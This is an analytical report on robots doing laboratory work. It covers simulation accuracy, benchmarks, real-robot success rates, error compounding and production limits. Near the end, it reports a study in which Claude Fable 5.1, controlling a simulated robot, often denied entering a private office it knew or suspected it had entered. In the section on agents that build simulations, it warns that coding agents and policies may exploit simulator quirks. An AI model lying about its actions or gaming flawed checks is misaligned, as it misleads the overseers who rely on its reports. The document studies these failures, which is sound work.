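A walking robot mainly deals with the ground and its own body, which engineers can measure in advance. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can often correct the error. Goldberg points out that handling objects leaves less room for error. Each new object also has its own weight, friction and stiffness.

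Simulators are also least accurate when objects touch. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that real materials deform under pressure, and that surfaces can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce this to a few contact points with simple rules for friction. This can produce forces that don't exist in reality, or a grasp that holds only in the simulation. Smaller time steps generally improve accuracy but slow the simulation.

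Soft objects and liquids take even more computation to model. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid tube, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, and a liquid can split into drops. Aggarwal and Welleck's *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) includes a simulated titration with 348,160 particles of liquid and allows simulations to run up to 200 times slower than real time. At that limit, one minute of pouring takes more than three hours to simulate, so simulation loses its usual advantage of fast, inexpensive practice.

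### The tools of 2026

Isaac Lab 3.0, released in November 2026, lets developers use Newton, an open-source physics engine founded by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes Newton's models of cables, cloth, rubber parts and loose grains. Newton can also model contact pressure across an area instead of at a few points, which better captures the friction when a part twists in a gripper. Samsung plans to use Newton to generate training data for robots that handle cables in refrigerator assembly. The material models would help simulate laboratory tubing and gloves, but NVIDIA doesn't list liquids among them.

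According to Docca, Isaac Lab 3.0 with the Newton engine produced up to 2.5 times as much simulated practice in a given time as Isaac Lab 2.3 with an older engine, PhysX. This figure is the best case from one test, in which a robot used camera images to handle objects.

At that rate, a developer could get the same practice in 40% of the time. Higher throughput can also affect whether a method works at all, since Xue and colleagues found that training often failed with only a few graphics chips but became reliable with tens of them. However, it doesn't make the simulated friction more accurate, so a policy could still learn the wrong grip. It also speeds up only the training. If a team spends three weeks building a scene and one week training, a 2.5-fold gain in training speed shortens the project from 4 weeks to 3.4.

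### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on 120 simulated tasks that involved picking up and placing household objects. All the robot data used to train the policies came from real robots, so the policies could not have memorised the simulated scenes. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of attempts.

Four of the policies also had ratings on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots, and both benchmarks ranked them in the same order. This is encouraging, but there are only 24 ways to order four policies, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The scores themselves agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a straight line.

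*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.96, between its simulated results for picking up objects and the results of 752 such tasks on RoboArena. The evidence for opening and closing things is weaker because it comes from fewer real trials.

Simulation is less reliable for predicting how well robots will do precise work. In its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot ran one policy on eight tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot. The correlation between the success rates was 0.96 for five general tasks but fell to 0.74 when the company included three tasks that needed precision. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. The robot's behaviour could differ even when the success rates were close. For example, the real robot picked up a spoon on its first try, while the simulated one typically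 needed many.

That simulator underestimated real performance, but others overestimate it. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in a simulator trained on data than they did in reality.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in simulation, and 50%, 70% and 90% in reality. The correlation is 1, but every simulated rate is far too low. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found a similar problem with safety. Its simulator ranked three policies correctly, and one policy knocked over the same object in simulation as on the real robot, but the simulator mispredicted how often unsafe outcomes would happen. A laboratory could use such a simulator to choose between two robots, but not to reliably estimate how many samples the chosen one would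 spill.

### How benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when most policies score so highly that it can no longer show which are better. This can happen because the set of tasks is fixed, or because developers often train policies in the same simulated scenes they use for testing, so a high score may only show that the policy has memorised the scenes. The best policy in the *X2Real Technical Report* succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in its training, but only 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

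Yang and colleagues try to delay saturation by making new tasks quick to add. A language model proposes a scene, such as a messy counter, and the simulator lets the objects settle under gravity. If an apple rolls off its plate, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

Close scores are even harder to tell apart when there are few trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a policy with a 90% success rate over 70 attempts could have a true rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 attempts, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. At two minutes each, those attempts would take a real robot 34 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. Simulated robots can make the attempts in parallel, which is a large advantage when developers want to know whether a small change has helped.

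### AI agents that build simulations

Simulation has required a lot of manual work. Reconstructing a single realistic scene from photographs can take more than an hour, and modelling a new material usually requires an expert. AI agents are now taking over much of this work. For example, the company MicroAGI uses them to create and calibrate the simulations in which it trains a robot to swap Ethernet cables.

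Aggarwal and Welleck used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to build 25 simulations of activities, including pouring wine, folding laundry and titration. For each activity, one agent did the research and wrote the code, including physics that existing engines lack. Four others checked the result, and the first agent fixed the problems they found. In the titration simulation, the liquid turns pink where the drops land, and the colour fades as the robot swirls the flask.

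The checks were needed because an agent that tried to break the simulations found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In one, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a pan. In another, pushing a football into the turf launched it at high speed, and a policy rewarded for scoring goals could easily have learned to exploit that.

The finished simulations beat the best earlier ones in 76% of comparisons of their physics, but the judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which had also built them. Aggarwal and Welleck checked some physical quantities against published measurements but didn't test whether skills learned in these simulations work on a real robot.

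*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) did test this, using a method that doesn't need an accurate simulator. A coding agent built a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace and practised in it to develop a set of programs for controlling the robot. It then made five attempts at each task on the real robot. After each attempt, it replayed what had happened in simulation, corrected the simulator where the two differed, and tried several fixes before choosing one for the next real attempt.

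This took about 10 minutes of robot time per task. In real trials of putting plates in a box, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, the final programs succeeded 26 times out of 30, compared with three for the best alternative method. All the tests used one type of robot, and a person had to reset the scene between trials.

Agents can do much of the work of building simulations, but someone still has to compare the simulations with the real world. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents tend to treat a simulator as a complete and correct description of the task, and may exploit its quirks. When the task is folding a towel, a few real trials can expose such mistakes quickly and cheaply. In a wet lab, a trial may use up expensive reagents, and faster computers don't shorten the days that cells take to grow.

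### Which milestones could come sooner?

Simulation could speed up progress most towards milestone 1, dependable work on one task in a familiar laboratory, if the task mainly involves rigid objects. Robots can already practise such tasks in laboratory simulators such as AutoBio and *Pipette*. Developers would still need real trials to establish that a robot is dependable, because success rates in simulation can differ greatly from real ones.

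Milestone 2 requires the same performance in an unfamiliar laboratory. Random variation in training is meant to make this possible, and the robot trained by Xue and colleagues coped with changes in table height, lighting and objects. An agent like the one in *SimEX* could also model a new laboratory from a photograph and adapt to it in a few trials. I expect simulation to help substantially with this milestone too, although results from X Square Robot show that unfamiliar conditions still cause many failures.

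For milestone 3, completing a whole protocol without help, simulation can provide only part of the practice. A robot could rehearse the order of the steps and learn to recover from a fallen tube. But a real protocol also involves foam, drops that cling to the outside of a pipette tip, and ingredients that turn solid. Aljalbout and colleagues note that complex fluid flow can be chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can change the outcome even if the model is perfect.

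Contamination depends only partly on how a robot moves. A simulator can record every time a pipette tip touches the wrong surface, so it could train a robot to avoid doing so. But it takes a real experiment to find out whether bacteria then grow in a dish of cells, and the result may come days after the mistake.

Milestone 4 depends on cost. Practice in a simulated copy of a customer's laboratory could reduce the cost of setting up each robot, but it wouldn't make the arms or sensors cheaper. Simulators also usually leave out wear, which loosens joints and changes how a robot moves. A robot's maker has to run real machines for months to learn how often they need repair.

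## How well do robots perform laboratory tasks?

Real robots trained on about 50 demonstrations succeed at short bench tasks, such as pouring from a container or starting a magnetic stirrer, in roughly 70% to 90% of attempts. They do worse with small tubes, screw caps and anything that needs two arms. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, and no robot carried out a whole biology protocol in any of the real-robot tests below.

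### What sets laboratory work apart

Most robots learn from recordings of household and tabletop tasks. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LabVLA* that these recordings rarely include pipettes, centrifuges, heating plates or transparent liquids. Collecting new data in a working laboratory is expensive because it takes specialised instruments, expert supervision and strict safety procedures.

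Transparent labware makes it hard for a robot to see what it is handling, and is hard even to draw on a computer. In *AutoBio*, Lan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard graphics program made visible errors with liquid inside a clear tube because it put the wrong surface in front. They had to make some surfaces opaque or switch to software that models how light passes through glass and liquid.

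Bright light also makes real robots less reliable. *BioProVLA-Agent* reports that overexposing the camera cut a robot's success rate at putting a small tube in a rack from 40% to 32%. After training on artificially brightened and darkened images, the robot succeeded 72% of the time with the same overexposure. For tightening a cap, overexposure cut the success rate from 28% to 12%, and the same training raised it only to 17%.

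Laboratory work also has tighter tolerances. A robot putting a mug on a shelf usually succeeds wherever on the shelf the mug ends up. *Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with transferring 50 milligrams of powder with an allowed error of 1 milligram, or 2%. The robot then has to control how hard it scoops and how much it tips out.

Many instruments have their own buttons and displays. One of the hardest tasks in *AutoBio* is operating the control panel of a thermal mixer, which heats and shakes samples. The scene can also change during the work, so *DexBioLab* (2026), a simulated biology laboratory, includes flames, vapour and bubbles.

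Some laboratory mistakes can't be seen when they happen. For example, a gripper that brushes the inside of a lid may contaminate cells that look normal for days. Robots are unreliable even at checking for mistakes that a camera can see. *BioProVLA-Agent* uses a vision-language model to judge whether each step is ready to start and whether it has worked. The best version judged 62 of 75 images correctly, an error rate of about one in six.

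Finally, protocols involve many more physical actions than written steps. *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists every action a robot would have to perform in 22 public protocols for growing cells. The protocols have 103 written steps in total but require 910 actions, which is about 41 per protocol and nearly nine per step. The simplest protocols need about 20 actions and the most complex more than 70, so even a low failure rate per action adds up.

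The written steps are short because their readers are trained, so a protocol may not mention moving a sample into another tube before centrifuging it. The 22 protocols also contained 258 conditions that a robot would have to check or wait for, such as a set time passing or the cells reaching a certain state.

Language models can do most of this translation, but performing the actions is much harder. On 20 of the protocols, GPT-5.3 scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions.

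### Results in simulated laboratories

*AutoBio* has 16 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Closing the lid of a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples, is rated easy, unscrewing a tube cap is rated medium, and operating a thermal mixer's control panel is among the hardest tasks. Lan and colleagues tested π0 and RDT, a model for two-armed robots, and found major weaknesses in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions. The benchmark appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but these results date from May 2025 and don't cover the latest models.

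LabUtopia is a simulated chemistry laboratory with a single robot arm. Ren and colleagues used six of its tasks to compare their own model, LabVLA, with eight others, and gave each model 120 attempts per task. LabVLA had the highest average success rate, at 71.1%, followed by π0 at 63.3%. The newer π0.5 averaged 52.4%. When the team changed the position or appearance of objects, LabVLA's average was almost the same, at 70.0%.

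These averages hide large differences between tasks. LabVLA pressed a button on every attempt but picked up labware in only 49% of attempts and poured liquid in 43%. Other models were even less consistent. GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's robot model, put a beaker on a heater in 99% of attempts but never succeeded at pouring.

Pouring is difficult because the robot has to tilt the container precisely, and the models received no information about the liquid's level. Better training data helped a small model called X-VLA. After Ren and colleagues trained it on simulated demonstrations of laboratory work that they had generated, its success at pouring in altered scenes rose from 25% to 65%, well above LabVLA's 34%.

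However, the liquid in those demonstrations was just a coloured shape that jumped from one container to the other when the robot made the right movement. X-VLA could have learned how to move the arm from the demonstrations, but not how a real liquid flows.

LabUtopia's longer experiments are far harder. Wu and colleagues report that success fell from 99% at the first step to under 2% at the seventh.

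*Labimus* tests both whether a robot finishes a task and whether the result is accurate. In its simulation, a humanoid with dexterous hands has to do six basic operations, such as opening the glass door of a balance, and a seven-step weighing procedure. Each grain of powder is a separate solid object, and the balance displays the mass that lands on it.

Wu and colleagues tested three policies, including π0, and found that a policy could complete a task without meeting the required tolerance. LabUtopia and most robot benchmarks would not detect this, because they record only whether the robot completed the task. A weighing that is off by 5 milligrams could count as a success even if the error ruined the experiment.

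### Why extra simulated data helped one model so much more

The *Pipette* benchmark shows how much results can depend on training. In *An Embodied Simulation Platform, Benchmark, and Data-Efficient Augmentation Framework for Wet-Lab Robotics* (2026), Liu, Jin and colleagues chose 11 tasks for a simulated robot arm and recorded 30 demonstrations of each. Software then replayed the recordings in the simulator, varying the lighting, camera positions and speeds and making small random changes to the arm's movements. It kept only the replays in which the task still succeeded.

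The team trained three models with and without this extra data and gave each 100 attempts per task. SmolVLA is a small VLA designed for cheap hardware. ACT is a simpler policy that learns by copying demonstrations. The table shows average success rates with and without the extra data.

| Tasks | ACT | SmolVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling samples and dishes (4 tasks) | 59.5% → 69.3% | 36.3% → 90.0% | 41.8% → 53.3% |
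| Opening and closing lids (4 tasks) | 79.3% → 83.5% | 63.0% → 83.5% | 65.8% → 68.0% |
| Placing and moving tubes and pipettes (3 tasks) | 55.0% → 26.3% | 29.3% → 42.7% | 4.7% → 9.0% |
| All 11 tasks | 65.5% → 62.7% | 44.1% → 74.7% | 40.4% → 46.5% |

SmolVLA gained about 31 percentage points and π0 only six, while ACT got slightly worse.

Half of SmolVLA's gain came from two tasks at which it had almost always failed. Its success rate rose from 0% to 92% at taking a Petri dish out of an incubator, and from 6% to 83% at closing a centrifuge lid. π0 had less to gain because it started higher, at 29% and 23%, but its success rate on the Petri dish task still rose only to 30%.

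How the team trained the models may explain much of the difference. The team updated all of SmolVLA but froze the part of π0 that interprets images and trained only the part that produces movements. Many of the new examples differed mainly in lighting and camera position, and a frozen visual system can't learn from those. π0 also processed half as many examples during training. Liu, Jin and colleagues didn't test π0 with full training, so this explanation is unproven.

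ACT's decline came mostly from two tasks that require precision. Its success rate fell from 58% to 3% at placing a tube on a balance, and from 67% to 5% at putting a pipette in its rack. Liu, Jin and colleagues suggest that the added variation made its movements less exact. The tube stands loose on the bench, so the gripper has to approach from the side, just above the surface, and a small error knocks the tube over.

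The *ProtoAct* project used the same simulator and also started from 30 demonstrations per task, but it varied only the lighting and speed. π0 closed the centrifuge lid in 96 of 100 attempts, up from 52 in the *Pipette* tests, while SmolVLA took out the Petri dish in 66, down from 92. The demonstrations may also have differed, but changes this large are a good reason not to treat one score as the limit of what a model can do.

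Every attempt at a *Pipette* task also began from the same position. The scores therefore measure how consistently a model can repeat a task, and are weak evidence that it could do the task at a different bench.

### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues also tested LabVLA and two general models on a real robot. They used a Franka arm, a common research robot, and recorded 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks. In the demonstrations, they varied the positions of the objects within a square 5 centimetres wide. They then tested each model with objects inside and outside that square, on a clear bench and a cluttered one, with 50 attempts per task in each condition. LabVLA's results in the easiest and hardest conditions were:

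| Task | Familiar positions, clear bench | New positions, cluttered bench |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking a liquid | 92% | 80% |
| Pouring a liquid | 86% | 72% |
| Using a magnetic stirrer | 88% | 74% |
| Inserting and removing a funnel | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 86.5% | 74.0% |

This is encouraging progress towards milestone 1, dependable work on one task in a familiar laboratory. But a robot that fails once in seven attempts on a clear bench isn't yet dependable, and moving an object a few centimetres is a much smaller change than moving the robot to another laboratory.

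Ren and colleagues conclude that LabVLA's simulated training carried over to a real robot. But π0.5, a general model without LabVLA's laboratory training, did nearly as well after the same 50 demonstrations, averaging 85.0% in the easiest condition and 71.5% in the hardest. DreamZero, another general model, did slightly better than LabVLA in both conditions. Specialised laboratory training therefore seems to matter little for simple tasks once a robot has local demonstrations, so laboratories can probably benefit directly from progress in general robot models.

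None of the four tasks used a pipette or a centrifuge. Ren and colleagues describe four levels of laboratory skill (apprentice, technician, specialist and scientist) and put LabVLA at the technician level. A specialist could also operate precision instruments and record measurements.

*BioProVLA-Agent* covers more of the small, awkward jobs that are routine in a biology laboratory. It trained low-cost arms on 15 tasks, 12 for one arm and three for two, with 100 demonstrations per task. The best policy averaged 64% on the one-arm tasks and 60% on all 15.

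Those averages are lower than LabVLA's despite twice as many demonstrations, but the two projects used different tasks, models and arms, so the reason is unclear. Differences within the lower-scoring project are easier to interpret. The policy that closed the centrifuge lid every time put a tube into the centrifuge in only 48% of attempts. The robot dropped a used 15-millilitre tube into the bin 90% of the time, but a 1.8-millilitre tube only 55% of the time. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because the robot did better with the smaller tube when placing each one in a rack.

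General-purpose language models can do some laboratory work without training on a robot. In *WetRobo*, a coding agent running on gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-6 Astra, removed a bottle cap in two laboratories. It also lifted the lid of a Petri dish after finding software to outline the lid in camera images, building a simulation of the bench to test grips, and working out how far the gripper closes when empty so it could tell when it had missed.

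The agent adapted to each laboratory's equipment. With one gripper, it checked its hold on the bottle cap by measuring grip force. The other gripper couldn't measure force, so the agent relied on images and on how far the gripper had closed. Oikawa and colleagues report that the task took 23 million tokens in one laboratory and 41 million in the other. That is a lot of computation for one task, although the agent can reuse the program it wrote.

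### How far laboratory work lags behind

Published laboratory results are probably one to two years behind the best results in general robotics. Much of this lag comes from researchers testing older models. *BioProVLA-Agent* came out in May 2026 and used a version of SmolVLA, then 11 months old. The *Pipette* results followed in June and used π0, then 20 months old. This part of the lag could shrink quickly, especially now that outside developers can train Physical Intelligence's latest models.

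Robots do worse at laboratory tasks partly because the work is difficult and laboratory data is scarce. In November 2026, NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 95% on 50 new tasks after five demonstrations of each. LabVLA had ten times as many demonstrations and reached 86.5% in its easiest condition. GR00T 2 scored only 65% at preparing a laboratory funnel, which it learned by watching people.

A lag of about one year seems reasonable for short tasks with sturdy objects. Two years is a better guess for small clear tubes, two-handed work and measured quantities, but there is much less evidence for that estimate. There is too little evidence to estimate the lag for sterile work.

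All these estimates are rough because the tests differ so much. The results for a single model, π0.5, show the problem:

| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' four laboratory tasks, easiest condition | Real robot | 85.0% |
| RoboDojo's 18 general tasks | Real robots | 12.8% |
| LabUtopia's six laboratory tasks | Simulation | 52.4% |
| RoboLab's 120 household tasks | Simulation | 28% |

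Robots probably scored higher on the laboratory tests because the tasks were easier and the robots had more relevant practice, rather than because laboratory work is easier than household work. Ren and colleagues chose short tasks and provided 50 demonstrations of each. RoboDojo includes much more precise work, such as putting tubes into narrow holes, and RoboLab tests models in scenes they have never practised in.

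The lag could also be longer than success rates indicate, because a robot can complete a task without doing it accurately enough for an experiment. But some of the difference in results may be due to resources, since many of the best general results come from companies with large collections of robot data, while university groups ran most of the laboratory tests.

None of the laboratory results above comes from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or their successors. The most useful addition would be a test of these models and the newest robot models on the same real laboratory tasks, with trained technicians for comparison. *LabDex* would be a good place to start because it has matching real and simulated set-ups and tasks that range from single skills to long workflows.

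## How far is a high success rate from dependable unattended work?

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its actions is still far from being able to work unattended, because a single bad action can ruin a protocol. Robots could close much of that gap by detecting and correcting their own mistakes. Even then, manufacturers would have to build the machines, and laboratories would have to buy them and learn to trust them.

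### How small errors add up

The cell-growing protocols in *ProtoAct* need about 41 physical actions each. If a robot succeeds at each action with probability *p*, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the experiment, the chance of completing a 41-action protocol is *p*⁴¹.

GR00T 2 averaged a 95% success rate on new tasks after five demonstrations. If a robot did that well on every action, it would complete only 12% of its runs. At 99% per action it would complete 66%, and at 99.9% it would complete 96%.

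To complete 95% of its runs, the robot could fail only about once in 800 actions. Most robot studies are too small to confirm such a low rate. A developer would need about 2,400 actions without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low.

Published scores also fall sharply as jobs get longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on simulated handling tasks but only about 12% on household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) says the household figure comes from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark and counts only fully completed tasks. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, so compounding explains only part of the drop.

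The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic in one way, because real failures tend to cluster, for example on a day when someone has knocked a camera out of alignment. A robot whose failures all fall on a few days would complete more runs than one with the same number of failures spread evenly.

### Noticing mistakes

Now suppose the robot notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those once. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, the share of actions that succeed on the first or second attempt is 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 98.8%. The share of completed protocols rises from 12% to about 61%.

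| Success per attempt | Protocols completed without recovery | Protocols completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 31% |
| 95% | 12% | 61% |
| 99% | 66% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

A robot that noticed every failure but was no more skilful would complete 90% of protocols. Halving the failure rate instead, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the share completed only to 35%, so dexterity alone would have to improve dramatically to have the same effect.

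These figures assume that every action can be repeated and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but neither is always true. A robot can pick up a dropped lid, but it can't recover a spilled sample, and a tube the camera couldn't locate the first time may be just as hard to locate again. If 20 of the 41 actions couldn't be repeated, the robot would complete 28% of its protocols instead of 61%.

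A checker can also cause errors by rejecting actions that succeeded. The model that checked images in *BioProVLA-Agent* was wrong about one time in six. If a checker wrongly rejected successful actions at that rate, it would raise six or seven false alarms per run. A robot that repeats an action after a false alarm does no harm if it is closing a lid, but if it is adding a reagent, it will add too much.

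General-purpose models are getting better at this kind of checking. Anthropic reports that its newer models more often recognise when a movement proposed by a VLA will fail, and are less likely to accept every proposal. On tasks the VLA can already do, it still performs somewhat worse under their supervision than alone, though the best supervisors now close most of that gap.

Feedback also helps robots recover from failures. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let Astra direct a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot's software reported whether each action had worked, so Astra could change its plan after a failure. The robot cleared away coffee bags and cartons, and fetched medicine that was out of view when the job began. These demonstrations show that recovery is possible, but they don't measure how often it works.

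A robot that notices a mistake also has to report it accurately. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The result is still a good reason for a laboratory to check a robot's work with separate instruments instead of relying on the robot's account.

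### Why biology hides errors

A camera can show that a household robot has dropped a toy, but the wrong clear liquid in a tube looks the same on camera as the right one. Contamination may not show until long after the robot has finished the protocol, when nobody knows which action caused it.

Hidden errors also cause most of the failures that remain once a robot can recover from visible ones. In the example above, 39% of the robot's protocols still fail. In about 87% of those failed runs, the first error would be one the robot missed, so it would carry on to the end and deliver a result that looked normal. That is often worse than stopping halfway, because someone may act on the result.

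Scientists already deal with hidden errors by running controls, which are samples whose correct result they know in advance, and by testing several copies of the same sample. The four copies of each recipe in Ginkgo's laboratory revealed that the machines were dispensing some ingredients unevenly. A robot could use the same methods and also weigh a tube before and after adding liquid. Weighing catches a wrong volume immediately, while a control may not reveal a fault until the experiment is over and has to be repeated.

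### Epoch AI's readiness review

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a review of what autonomous robots could do. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, sorted 14 tasks into five levels of readiness:

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
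| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world on a limited scale | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

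Warehouse picking shows that robots can reach the reliability a long protocol needs. Rivière and Denain used interviews with roboticists to estimate a success rate of over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. But these robots repeat one fairly simple action in a workspace designed for them. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

Robots did nearly as well at other narrow jobs. One from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. With the error recovery described above, a 99.4% success rate per action would be just enough to complete 95% of 41-action protocols. But a protocol contains many kinds of action, and the robot would have to do all of them that well.

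Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 2.5 times as long as a person's eight-hour shift, so a robot that is 2.5 times slower would do as much work in a day as the person, and one that is ten times slower would do a quarter as much. Longer hours also don't prevent some laboratory samples from spoiling when they wait too long at room temperature.

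The main obstacle was transferring skills to new tasks and places. Developers had trained most of the robots for particular tasks in particular places, and few had tested them elsewhere. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a robot can't transfer its skills unless someone has shown that it can.

### What the autumn results changed

The finding that developers rarely demonstrate transfer is now out of date, at least for housework. In September, Figure sent humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model trained on the same task data, but not first on Figure's large collection of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials.

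腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. If the robot tidied rooms at the average rate of 56%, it must have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Figure had trained the robots on these three jobs elsewhere, so the test is evidence of transfer to new homes and objects but not to new tasks.

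The start-up Sunday went further with a single task, folding laundry. Its wheeled robot, Memo, did 121 folding jobs in 20 unfamiliar homes this autumn, with no extra training for any of them. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that Memo handled 1,860 items and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. Rivière and Denain had rated laundry folding as validated in the lab, and these results would move it up to pilot deployment.

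The 99.8% is a share of time, so it can't be used as a success rate. If each job took an hour, remote operators would have been in control for about 15 minutes in total. Interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so there would have been at least five. A laboratory that wanted to leave the robot alone overnight would care more about the number of interventions than their length.

Sunday has proposed a standard for clearer reporting, called "Solve", according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Under it, a company would state which tasks its robot can do, where the robot was tested, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place.

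The review's view of general-purpose models also needs updating. In February, Rivière and Denain expected these models to help mainly with planning and tracking progress. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has directly controlled real robot arms, succeeding in 41% of attempts on Ember-0. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading model's odds of success on them rose 21-fold over the next three months.

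Robots still do worse on demanding work than on simple work. On the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Robots' Last Exam opened to the public in November with ten real workplace settings. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its handling tasks, which come from jobs such as making milk tea and coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

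### The driverless-car precedent

It is hard to judge from a demonstration how close a robot is to routine use. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* quotes Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, as saying that people, including himself, are poor judges of progress in robotics. The article adds that in some of the most impressive demonstrations, a person is steering the robot remotely. People can also be too pessimistic, as Holson was about his own Robot Olympics.

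Driverless cars offer a record of how long the next stage can take:

- **October 2005:** Five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.
- **November 2007:** Six finish a DARPA course that includes other traffic.
- **January 2009:** Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo.
- **October 2015:** A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public streets in Austin, Texas.
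- **October 2020:** Waymo opens a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area.
- **June 2024:** Waymo opens its San Francisco service to everyone.

Self-driving cars took 15 years to get from the desert race to a public service, and five years from the first solo ride. Developers spent much of that time on rare situations, such as unusual roadworks, that a car might not meet in a short demonstration but would meet in daily service.

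Laboratory robots have arguably not yet had an equivalent of the 2015 ride, because none of the laboratory tests on real robots described earlier included a whole biology protocol. If they followed the same timeline, routine service would be more than five years away.

The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic in two ways. A laboratory can fix its racks in place, buy tubes that are easy to grip and keep people out of the robot's way, whereas a city can't rearrange its streets for a car. And except in work with dangerous materials, most laboratory mistakes waste materials and time without injuring anyone, so a developer can let a robot fail hundreds of times and learn from each failure, which would be unacceptable on a public road.

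In another way, the comparison with driverless taxis is too optimistic, because handling objects leaves less room for error than moving around does, and laboratory work involves a much wider range of actions than driving. On balance, robots could be routinely running a few common protocols in a carefully arranged laboratory sooner than driverless taxis became routine, but dependable work in any laboratory could easily take as long as the taxis did.

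### After the software works

Better software can reach existing robots within days, but new robots have to be built. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, though from a small base and mostly for research and marketing. Arm production was doubling only about every eight years.

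With unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Current world production of these gears is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Hands with many joints would lower that limit.

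Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume people, not robots, would still run the factories.

These limits would probably affect laboratories less than other buyers, because a robot bolted to a bench doesn't need legs, and 1% of the arms made in 2025 would be 5,700 machines. Humanoids would be scarcer, because laboratories would have to compete for them with factories and warehouses. For now, useful skill is scarcer than hardware. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) concludes that the humanoid industry "is scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor".

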